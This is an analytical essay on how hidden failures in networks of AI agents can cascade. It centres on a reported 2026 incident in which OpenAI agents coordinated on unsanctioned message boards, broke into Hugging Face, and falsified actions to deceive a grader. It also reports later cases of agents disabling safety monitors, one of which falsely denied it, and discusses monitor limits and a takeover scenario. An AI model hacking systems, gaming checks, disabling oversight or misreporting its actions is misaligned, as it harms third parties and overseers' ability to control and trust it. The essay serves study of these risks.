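OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication began because it had trained models to cooperate through an official tool, and they applied the habit elsewhere. This is plausible, but the rise in such communication during training doesn't show that the official tool caused it. OpenAI had also improved its search to find the kinds of behaviour it had seen in July. A search in May, before anyone knew what to look for, might have found less.

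### How much outsiders could check

The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. OpenAI gave them around 1,300 records of agents' work, which covered over 90 percent of the activity on the main board during the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR states that, apart from the cases it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

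There was so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no clear case of it lying, but were not confident they would have recognised one.

In about 7 percent of the records, agents had also falsified actions in small tests of ways to deceive the automatic grader. All the examples the researchers found were easy to spot, but more careful falsification would be harder to find.

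The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the training runs, OpenAI's handling of earlier warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the planned remedies. The investigation therefore provides good independent evidence of how the agents behaved in July. But who noticed what in May and June matters more for the argument about hidden failures, and that account comes only from OpenAI.

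### Seen but not understood

The incident fits the latent-failure argument in several respects. An internal team, the on-call staff and the people who repaired Artifactory each had part of the evidence, much like the two groups at FirstEnergy before the 2003 blackout. The July repair dealt with the crash and one security flaw, but OpenAI then restarted the evaluation with the same research model and tasks that no model could solve. Nobody had recognized that the agents' habit of building such boards needed fixing.

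The alert on 19 July also depended on luck. It came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, and that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without the alert, OpenAI would probably still have learned the truth, though perhaps later, because Hugging Face had already found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation.

The attack had slowed before OpenAI intervened, partly because a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including all the main coordinators the researchers had identified. Nobody outside OpenAI can explain why they stopped, though the researchers suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, two days after the break-in began.

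OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The boards themselves seem less rare. Agents created one in May, exchanged messages on a second copy of Artifactory in June, and started at least two more boards on 8 July. METR notes that similar boards have appeared among other companies' agents.

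However, this process was about as easy to detect as a hidden failure could be. It crashed a shared service, set off a network alarm, and left tens of thousands of readable messages. The agents openly described cheating and hacking in their written reasoning, and the outside researchers found no case where an agent said it falsified records in order to deceive people. Anyone who read a few pages of the board in June would have had a good idea of what was going on. People failed mainly in judgement and communication, since they received signals but didn't recognise what they meant.

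The detection lag was therefore about two weeks if one team's sighting counts as detection, and more than nine weeks if the people responsible had to understand the problem. For the break-in alone, the alert came after eight days and OpenAI made the connection after nine.

OpenAI had also run the evaluation without many of the safeguards that its customers' agents have, to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI says its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced attempts to compromise computer systems more than 100-fold. Its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

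These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests of an incident it had already studied. Even a hundredfold reduction would not rule out a board in a large enough network. If it applied equally to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain, and one agent can start a board. A smaller group would have been much less likely to succeed, though, because the agents relied heavily on each other's discoveries. An earlier call to the security team would have helped only if the team had acted on it, and the call on 27 June did not stop anything.

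The damage was also limited. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that the agents earned no money and bought no computing power, so they depended entirely on machines that other people paid for. OpenAI was able to end the evaluation when it decided to, although on 29 July it found one more version of the research model still running. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in November that he thought the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI was close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is his personal estimate and that the incident does not provide a rate of future risk.

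### New rules, and agents that switched off monitors

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Before July, this monitoring covered many of its main training runs and most internal programming work, but not the evaluations in which the attack happened.

Under OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the alert on 27 June had counted as severe, the rule would have required them to pause the run, which they let continue even after establishing that the alarm was real. The rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are common, since each one could interrupt expensive work. OpenAI is also defining who can stop a run and making unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate.

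To address the causes, OpenAI is also separating its sandboxes from the internet with several independent barriers, so that an agent can't get out through a single flaw in a program like Artifactory. It is training models to report a broken task or stop safely, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Monitoring chains of thought works only while models write down what they intend to do. The agents in July made no apparent effort to hide their reasoning, but a later model might.

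In October, two agents interfered with the monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that on 3 October an agent suppressed automatic security alerts during a testing task. It had interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering safety notifications too. Three days later, another agent removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied it. OpenAI did not class either case among its most severe. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases in which agents started software with monitoring switched off.

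Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI has no satisfactory explanation yet. It is making its monitors harder for models to disable, and testing whether the models look for excuses to avoid oversight. In the meantime, regular test alerts would reveal suppressed alerts like those of 3 October, just as they could have exposed FirstEnergy's frozen alarm program. To find software that started without a monitor, OpenAI would need a complete list of what its agents are running.

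## How a local fault becomes a system-wide failure

In a cascade, the failure of one part causes others to fail. Without a cascade, a fault in one agent or server does only local damage, however long it goes unnoticed. When OpenAI's agents crashed Artifactory in July 2026 by using it too heavily, even agents that had done nothing unusual lost access to it.

### Failures that multiply

The simplest model of a cascade, called a branching process, assumes that each failure causes m others on average. Those cause m² more, and so on, so the expected total, including the first failure, is

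1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m).

The total is 2 for m = 0.5, 10 for m = 0.9 and 100 for m = 0.99. Raising m by only 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, makes the average cascade ten times as large. When m is above 1, the sum is infinite, and a cascade can grow until few working parts are left, like an outbreak whose reproduction number is above 1.

It is hard to tell from small incidents how close m is to 1. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, 61 percent of first failures cause no others at m = 0.5, and 37 percent still cause none at m = 0.99. Cascades at m = 0.99 average 100 failures because a few are very large, although most are small.

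The model also assumes that m stays the same throughout the cascade, which is not true of overload. Suppose ten servers share the work equally, each running at 80 percent of its capacity. If two fail, the other eight can carry the load by running at full capacity. If three fail, the other seven would have to run at 114 percent, so they all fail.

### Thresholds, overload and dependence

Network models also take account of which parts are connected. In the sociologist Duncan Watts's 2002 paper *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks*, a part fails once a certain share of its neighbours have failed. If that threshold is 18 percent, one failed neighbour is enough to bring down a part with five neighbours (20 percent) but not a part with six (about 17 percent). A single failure can spread widely only if the parts that one failed neighbour can bring down form a connected group that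 runs through the whole network.

Large cascades occur only in networks with an intermediate number of links. With very few links, a failure cannot spread far, and with very many, each part has enough healthy neighbours to survive. Near the upper end of the intermediate range, nearly all failures stop immediately, but the rare exception spreads to almost the entire network. Such a network could survive thousands of shocks and then collapse after one that looked no different. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe from large cascades.

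Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai modelled overload in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002). In their model, traffic takes the shortest route, and each node can carry somewhat more than its usual load. When a node fails, its traffic moves to other routes and may overload them. If a few nodes carried much of the traffic, losing one of them could break up the network, while losing a random node rarely did much harm. Networks with evenly spread traffic were much more robust.

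In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the computers that control it and run on its electricity. A node keeps working only if its partner in the other network works and it is still connected to the largest surviving cluster in its own. The researchers removed nodes at random from one network until a share p remained, then followed the failures back and forth between the two.

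If links are random and each node has k of them on average, a single network keeps a large working cluster as long as p, the fraction of nodes left after the initial failure, is above 1/k. A pair of networks that depend on each other needs p above about 2.46/k. With four links per node, a single network can lose 75 percent of its nodes before the cluster disappears, while the pair collapses after losing 39 percent. The pair also collapses more suddenly. A single network's cluster shrinks gradually to nothing, but in the pair about 31 percent of the nodes are still working just before they all fail together.

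These models fit real power grids poorly. Electricity divides among all available lines rather than following the shortest route, so one failed line can overload another far away. In 2010, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack tested such models on data from the eastern United States in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* They found that measures based only on connections could be misleading.

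A more detailed model can reverse the finding that interdependence makes networks more vulnerable. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (2017), Korkali and colleagues modelled a grid whose communication network helped to control it during a cascade. In all but the most extreme case, closer coupling made the grid less vulnerable. The abstract models can show how an abrupt collapse could happen, but we can't assume their numerical limits hold for a network of AI agents.

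### When a failure outlasts its cause

Some systems stay down after the original problem has gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A trigger pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there.

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Each user's program waits one second for an answer, then tries again, up to two more times. The server then freezes for half a minute. Every request times out and is sent three times in all, so demand rises to 700 × 3 = 2,100 attempts a second. When the server starts working again, it receives more than twice the load it can handle. It answers so late that the programs have already given up and sent the request again, so it runs at full capacity but does hardly any useful work.

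After the freeze ends, the server stays overloaded for as long as users keep sending 700 new requests a second. It can recover without other help only if the load falls below 1,000 / 3 ≈ 333 new requests a second. At any load between 333 and 1,000, the server can run normally for years but won't recover on its own from a long enough freeze. Before the freeze, a monitor would show the server at a healthy 70 percent of capacity.

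Waiting longer between attempts is a common remedy, but it mainly gives a short disturbance time to pass. If every request still fails and each program still tries three times, demand eventually returns to 2,100. Limiting total retries works better, because if they can add at most 10 percent to the normal load, demand never exceeds 770 and the server recovers by itself.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild*, a 2022 paper by Lexiang Huang and colleagues, describes 22 such failures at 11 organisations, drawn from public incident reports. It attributes at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to this mechanism. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so these counts don't show how common such failures are.

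### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS rents out computing and storage to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault in one of its databases disrupted many of its services in Northern Virginia for over 14 hours. AWS explains how in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

DynamoDB is a database used by AWS's customers and many of AWS's own services. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the DNS Planner regularly wrote a new plan for the addresses, and another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor in separate locations so that the work could continue if one failed.

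Before an Enactor applied a plan, it checked once that the plan was newer than the one in use. On 19 October, one Enactor passed this check but then ran into unusually long delays. During those delays, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones. At that moment, the first Enactor applied its old plan to DynamoDB's main address. The second Enactor then deleted that plan because it was out of date. The deletion removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the system in an inconsistent state that none of the Enactors could repair.

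AWS calls this a latent race condition, the same kind of bug that disabled the alarms in the 2003 blackout. The AWS fault could occur only because the company ran more than one Enactor, a redundancy it had added for safety.

| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB's addresses disappear, and new connections fail |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 02:25 | Engineers restore the addresses, but the system that manages AWS's rented servers becomes overloaded |
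| 04:14 | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of that system |
| 05:28 | The system recovers, but leaves a backlog of network settings |
| 06:52 | Monitoring detects that health checks are failing on healthy equipment |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of equipment that fails these checks |
| 13:50 | Customers can start new servers normally |
| 14:20 | The event ends |

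Engineers fixed the original fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage continued for almost 12 hours. The longest delay began with EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management system keeps a short-term lease on each physical machine and needs the DynamoDB database to renew it. While DynamoDB was down, leases gradually expired. When it came back, the management system tried to renew so many leases at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. This is a metastable failure, because retries kept it going after its original cause was gone. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it.

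AWS's load balancers, which divide traffic among servers, then made matters worse by running health checks on new servers before those servers had received their network settings. The checks alternately failed and passed, so the software kept taking healthy equipment out of service and putting it back. The extra work slowed the health-check system, which caused the software to remove more equipment.

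The fault had been latent, but its effects were obvious immediately and engineers found the source within an hour, so the outage's severity did not come from slow detection. Servers that were already running kept working, and DynamoDB remained available in other regions. Overload and lost connections are destructive, but people usually notice them quickly.

### Errors that look like answers

A mistake by an AI agent can spread much more quietly because it reaches the next agent as an ordinary message, with no error code or extra load. Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this in *The Hallucination Snowball* with four agents that wrote financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a short text, and the fourth reviewed it. Each agent after the first saw only the previous agent's output.

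Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures after the first step. In a version of the pipeline with no checks, 60.7 percent of the errors reached the final report. Most of the others disappeared when the third agent turned the calculations into a short text, perhaps partly because it left out some of the figures.

The errors also became harder to recognise. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the source documents, flagged 72.0 percent of them after the first step but only 50.9 percent in the final report. Singh and Pawar give the example of a cost misstated as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent calculates a percentage rise from the false figure, the third attributes the rise to supply-chain problems, and the reviewer sees a consistent account.

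Later agents can do more about an earlier agent's error if they have the original question. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025), a planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor answered it again, and a critic reviewed the result. All three agents saw the question. The table covers eight combinations of three models on 263 questions from standardised exams. Its counts of wrong final answers are calculated from the accuracies that Barrak reports.

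| Model that answered first | Questions attempted | Wrong first answers | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 526 | 213 | 84 |
| Claude Sonnet | 789 | 106 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 789 | 58 | 57 |

The pipelines corrected about 60 percent of GPT-4o's errors, after subtracting new mistakes by later agents. They corrected 18 percent of Claude's errors and almost none of those made by Gemini, the strongest model in the test. When Gemini answered first, the later agents were either weaker models or Gemini itself, so they often could not give a better answer. A network that runs on the best available model may likewise have no better model to check its work. All three models are now old, but a newer set would face the same problem.

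An agent sometimes adopts another agent's error even when it has good evidence of its own. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the documents or database descriptions they needed for five sets of tasks. They compared each model's answers with and without a message from another agent. The models answered correctly 2,667 times without the message. In 297 of those cases, or 11.1 percent, they answered incorrectly after seeing it. The highest rate for any model on any set of tasks was 32 percent. Gong and colleagues examined 82 cases and found that the model had copied the sender's exact mistake in 77 of them.

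The 11.1 percent understates the effect of a wrong message, because many messages in the test were right. In the tests large enough to detect a difference, calling the message an unverified tool output didn't reduce copying. Neither telling the model to prioritize its own evidence nor having it answer before reading the message helped. But messages were useful overall. When the sender was right, removing its message lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points on the three sets of tasks where the researchers tried this.

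Automatic scoring can exaggerate how far an error spreads. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a trip planned by three agents, one of whom had been given the wrong destination. If another agent reported this mistake, the scoring program could count the report as a new error. Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the agent's final answer.

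### The shape of the network

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) traced one false claim through six popular programs for running teams of agents. The claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six programs, every agent eventually adopted it, including in teams with an agent assigned to review the work.

In two systems with a central coordinator, a false claim reached all the agents when it started with the coordinator. When it started with an ordinary worker, it reached 9.7 percent of them in one system and 15.9 percent in the other.

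These results describe a persistent fault rather than a passing mistake. Xie and colleagues had put the false claim in one agent's standing instructions, so the agent read it as part of its job. When they instead inserted a false claim into the agents' messages, it reached the final result in fewer than 12 percent of runs for most combinations of software and task, but in 47 percent for one combination.

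Their model gives a condition for early growth. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts a claim from a neighbour in one round, and δ the chance that an agent drops it again. The claim grows at first if

βρ > δ,

where ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the links reinforce one another. For ten agents that all talk to each other, ρ is 9. For a coordinator exchanging messages with nine workers, it is √9 = 3. If agents drop a claim 30 percent of the time, it grows in the first network when β is above 3.3 percent and in the second when β is above 10 percent.

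In the experiments, the best estimates of δ were between 0 and 2.5 percent, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim. The formula doesn't cover chains in which messages go only one way. Such a chain has no loops, so its ρ is 0, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

An older experiment suggests that a coordinator can also protect a team. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) reports that faulty agents lowered accuracy by 23.7 percent in a chain, 10.5 percent in a group of equals, and 5.5 percent in a hierarchy, where the top agent could compare several answers to the same task. This fits the later finding, since a coordinator can stop a worker's error but spreads its own errors to everyone.

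Agents with equal roles that see each other's answers can also settle on a false one. In one example in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents that could all see each other's answers disagreed at first about whether frightened spiders run towards people for protection. By the third round, all seven agreed that they do, which is false. This single example doesn't show how often this happens. In another example, one agent gave the group's "sustained agreement" as its reason for calling a different claim true.

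*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against large cascades from a single agent. The study tested three Qwen models in six kinds of team, on questions that required facts from several documents. A factual error lowered the team's accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average when it was given to one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in material that all the agents shared.

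Most of the teams could absorb a fault in one agent, but not an error in material that all their agents shared. The teams running the oldest of the three models were not very accurate to begin with. In one of these teams, where all the agents could talk to each other, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent after an error in the shared material. A false entry in a document that thousands of agents read is probably a greater danger than one agent that misreads a true entry. It can also cause a system-wide failure without a cascade, because the error doesn't have to pass from agent to agent.

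### Keeping a failure local

A server can protect itself from overload by load shedding, or rejecting requests that it can't finish in time. In the example with 2,100 attempts a second, the server could reject the excess and complete 1,000 a second. Only 700 new requests arrive each second, so it would soon catch up. This works only if rejecting a request takes much less work than answering it, and people whose requests are rejected still have no service. At AWS, limits on new work helped the EC2 management system recover, but customers still had requests rejected for hours.

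A circuit breaker works on the caller's side. When a program's calls to a service keep failing, it stops them for a while, then lets a few through as a test and resumes if they succeed. This gives the service time to recover and lets the program use a substitute. However, a circuit breaker normally reacts to errors and delays, so a wrong answer that arrives on time gets through. AWS's support website could bypass one of its parts if that part didn't respond. During the outage, the part responded with invalid data, and the website locked out legitimate users.

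An automatic cut-off can also spread a failure by disconnecting healthy parts, as AWS's health checks did. AWS is now limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

A circuit breaker for agents has to respond to the content of their work as well as to errors. Pan and colleagues recommend interrupting a network when its agents' judgements become too similar, when one agent becomes too dominant, or when many agents depend on the same source. Similar judgements are an ambiguous sign, since agents should also agree when the answer is obvious. Pan and colleagues also advise checking important actions against the original authorisation instead of a version passed along by other agents. This check would have stopped the OpenAI agent that took another agent's "GO" as permission.

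Companies can also divide a service into cells, separate copies that each serve some of the users. With 20 equal cells, a fault that stays in one affects 5 percent of users. But it is hard to find everything the cells still share. AWS keeps its regions separate, yet for about an hour and a half during the outage, some Redshift database users around the world could not run queries because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Agents in separate cells may still run the same model or read the same documents, and the results from Yu and colleagues suggest that such shared faults do the most damage. Updating one cell at a time helps if the fault becomes visible before the next cell gets the update.

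Checks between agents can catch the quiet errors that load limits and circuit breakers miss. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, a program that compared figures after every step reduced surviving errors to 16.2 percent, compared with 58.4 percent when it ran only at the end. Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the method, but the two setups differed in more than timing. The early checks passed corrections to the next agent, while the final check could only report a problem because no agent was left to fix it.

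Repeating the check added little. The program missed 24.6 percent of the errors after the first agent, 48.3 percent after the second and 89.3 percent after the third. If these misses were independent, the program would miss about 10.6 percent of errors at all three checks. It missed 23.1 percent, nearly as many as at the first check alone, although some of those errors later disappeared from the report. The program also had the correct figures to compare against, which a company usually lacks for new work.

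A check with no reference to compare messages against can block useful messages by mistake, so blocking does more good than harm only if enough of its alarms are correct. Gong and colleagues estimate that about 66 percent must be correct on database tasks, and about 94 percent on one set of questions. Giving the receiving agent a general warning helped a little, but telling it exactly where the error was helped most.

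Xie and colleagues tested a more elaborate defence that splits messages into separate claims and records where each came from. It blocks claims that contradict confirmed ones and can search for outside evidence on the rest. In their experiments, it kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89 percent of runs.

Checking takes time and money. Barrak's structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model, and some were eight to ten times slower. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) suggests adjusting the amount of checking to the current level of risk. This would save money when people judge the risk correctly, but a latent fault makes a system look safer than it is, so people could reduce the checks just where they are needed.

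When a cascade spreads across organisations, one organisation may be unable to stop it alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that some failures arise between agents that no single organisation controls. A company can isolate its own agents and correct its own records, but if its agents have already sent a false figure to a supplier's agents, it has to ask the supplier to find every decision that used the figure.

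## Whether a system-wide failure could become a catastrophe

A supplier that acts on a false figure from another company's agents may lose money or time but can usually recover. A failure becomes a catastrophe only if it kills huge numbers of people before engineers can repair it, or destroys something vital that they can't restore.

Late discovery makes both outcomes more likely. But a fault that everyone notices immediately can also do a lot of damage. In July 2024, for example, a security update crashed millions of computers.

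### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs in the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a new file of detection rules to its customers' Windows machines. Machines that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centres lost the use of their computers.

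The fault had been latent for about five months. CrowdStrike traced it to a type of rule introduced in February, which had 21 fields although Falcon supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. A rule in the July file did use that field, so Falcon tried to read a value beyond the end of the list. The program that checked new rules before release was also written as if there would be 21 values, so it approved the file. CrowdStrike then released the file to everyone without trying it on a small group first.

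The crashes were obvious, and CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. Recovery took much longer because a machine that keeps crashing often can't download a correction. Technicians had to start many machines in a special mode and delete the file by hand, sometimes after finding the key to an encrypted disk. At 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or 21 hours each for 100,000 technicians. CrowdStrike reported that about 97 percent of its Windows installations were running again after six days, and about 99 percent after ten.

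The harm stayed far below a catastrophe for several reasons. The update didn't affect Macs or Linux machines. Deleting one file repaired a machine, and its data was normally intact. Hospital staff could write on paper, and airline staff could write boarding passes by hand. The computers that crashed mostly handled information about physical work, such as which crew should fly which plane, and didn't control the planes themselves.

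The fault met the first two of the four conditions for a hidden catastrophe, if a company's own update system counts as a means of spreading. It did not meet the third, but faster detection would have helped very little because millions of machines already had the file. Releasing the file in stages would have helped much more.

### Accidents without a single cause

After a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, Perrow developed the best-known argument that some system-wide accidents are unavoidable. A relief valve had stuck open, but a control-room light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling.

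In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow based his argument on two properties of such plants, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators can't immediately understand. Tight coupling means that there is little slack between steps. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US government patient safety site, many health care organisations are complex in this sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled, because their processes can't wait once they have started.

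Parts of any large system fail all the time. In a complex system, some of these failures will eventually combine in confusing ways. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble will spread before the operators understand it. Perrow concluded that such systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent.

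Networks of agents can have both properties. One agent can use another's output within seconds, and a person who reads a single message may not be able to predict its effect three agents later. Agents also react to each other, which can create problems that none of them had alone. In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins recounts Perrow's observation that most ship collisions involve vessels that were not on a collision course until they noticed each other and changed direction.

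Under Perrow's argument, a failure has to stay hidden only until it is too late for the operators to prevent the accident. At Three Mile Island, that took a few hours. The fault doesn't have to spread unnoticed for months. The argument also doesn't establish how bad the accident will be. That depends on what the system can destroy, so a complex, tightly coupled network that writes advertisements could have normal accidents every week without killing anyone.

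The theory has also drawn criticism as a general account of accidents. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins argues that it applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are poorly defined, that it appears wrong in some crucial respects, and that it is of little use for policy. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) discusses Perrow's main example. Many investigators would explain such an accident by bad management instead of technology, for instance by asking who had been told about earlier valve failures. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* points out that complexity and tight coupling can't produce an accident by themselves, since something still has to go wrong.

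The theory also seems impossible to refute with evidence. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* (Silvast and Kelman, 2013) gives two reasons. However long a system runs without an accident, Perrow can say that the accident has not happened yet. And whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. The 2025 AWS outage illustrates the second problem. A single race condition caused the failure if the system is only the software that managed DynamoDB's addresses, but the outage looks like exactly what Perrow described if the system is the whole region, with its server leases and health checks.

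Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory because designers often behave as if it were false. This seems right, but although the theory gives engineers a reason to look for dangerous combinations, it isn't evidence that a particular network contains one.

### Organisations with good safety records

From the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers, that ran hazardous operations for years with very few serious accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists features that researchers credit for these safety records, such as independent backups, authority for the people closest to a problem, constant training, learning from near misses, and practice in imagining how things could fail.

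The political scientist Scott Sagan compared this view with Perrow's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, reproduces the comparison. One disagreement is about redundancy. High-reliability theorists think duplication can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts, while Perrow's side replies that it makes the system harder to understand and encourages people to take risks. The two sides also disagree about who should decide in an emergency. A complex system needs decisions by people on the spot, but a tightly coupled one needs central control, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both.

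Sagan tested the two views on US nuclear weapons, where there was every reason to put safety first, and found evidence of many close calls. Borrie describes a 1961 accident in which a B-52 bomber dropped two four-megaton bombs over North Carolina. One began its detonation sequence, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion after the other safety devices had failed. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip at the North American Aerospace Defense Command produced a warning that the Soviet Union had launched a massive missile attack, and it took some time to establish that the alarm was false.

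The chip failure is the nearest historical case of a small hardware fault reaching a system that could have killed hundreds of millions of people. The false warning was extremely conspicuous, so the failure was not silent, and people could check the warning before any launch. A network that acted on such warnings automatically would have removed this human check, which was the most important step.

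Both sides can cite the nuclear record. Nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon by accident, but Borrie lists 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when states may have come close to using one. The lack of accidental detonations is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. By the 3/n rule for failure-free tests, 81 years without one since 1945 imply only that the rate is below about 3.7 percent a year, at 95 percent confidence. Even that assumes the risk stayed constant, which it clearly did not. The close calls are also hard to interpret, because a safeguard that stops an accident at the last moment has still worked.

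The disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory. Perrow himself cited air traffic control as a system that better organisation and technology had made less complex and less tightly coupled. AI companies could do the same, for instance by adding delays before irreversible actions. They can also rehearse emergencies far more cheaply than a navy can, by running a simulated network thousands of times.

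However, high-reliability organisations learn from experience with equipment that changes slowly. A company that replaces its models every few months may learn little about this year's agents from last year's near misses. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff found agents using an unsanctioned message board, which was a good near miss to learn from, but they let the run continue.

### When much of the automation fails together

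Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a different kind of failure in mind. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, expects one danger to come from systems that want to increase their own influence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training keeps whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence would score well, because a good score leads people to use it more.
2. While people can still replace such a system, it gains most by being useful and looking harmless.
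3. People hand over more and more work, until society could no longer recover if much of the automation failed together.
4. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes some systems fail. This puts others in situations unlike their training, and they fail too.
5. The influence-seeking systems no longer benefit from cooperating, and people can't get rid of them afterwards.

The third and fourth steps require only that people depend on AI. Ordinary programs without aims could fail together in a crisis, and many people could die if food or power depended on them. The other steps require the systems to have hidden aims. Christiano says the last step is the key difference between his scenario and a normal accident, because people can at least start to rebuild after an accident.

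He doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he admits that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". The behavior of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provides mixed evidence. They recruited others for goals nobody had given them, but did so openly and without any apparent interest in lasting power.

Christiano also worries that if people promptly fix every small failure, they will never get a medium-sized warning. This could happen, but small failures are warnings too. The Hugging Face attack did no lasting large-scale harm, yet it led OpenAI to change its monitoring rules.

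The first half of his essay describes a failure without a crisis, in which systems pursue whatever people can easily measure. A police force might reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them, and advisers might convince investors that their money was doing good when it wasn't. Things would slowly get worse as the measurements themselves became unreliable, much as Eurisko's rule H59 corrupted the scores that should have exposed it. People might sense that something was wrong but never agree on what it was or when it began.

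### Small disruptions that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI with an "accumulative" path, in which AI causes many disruptions that are each too small to threaten civilisation. Together, these disruptions weaken the economy, public trust and government until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake images and tailored propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and insecure household devices have become tools for attacking infrastructure. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust prevents governments from working together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

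Very little of this is hidden. Everyone in the story can see the unemployment, the propaganda and the blackout, but they miss how little resilience they have left. The trigger is also much larger than the argument requires. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too.

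Whether small disruptions accumulate depends on how fast people repair the damage. Suppose each disruption destroys 5 percentage points of some capacity, such as a country's ability to deliver medicines, and people repair a share f of all outstanding damage before the next one. The damage just after each disruption then approaches

damage = 5 / f percentage points.

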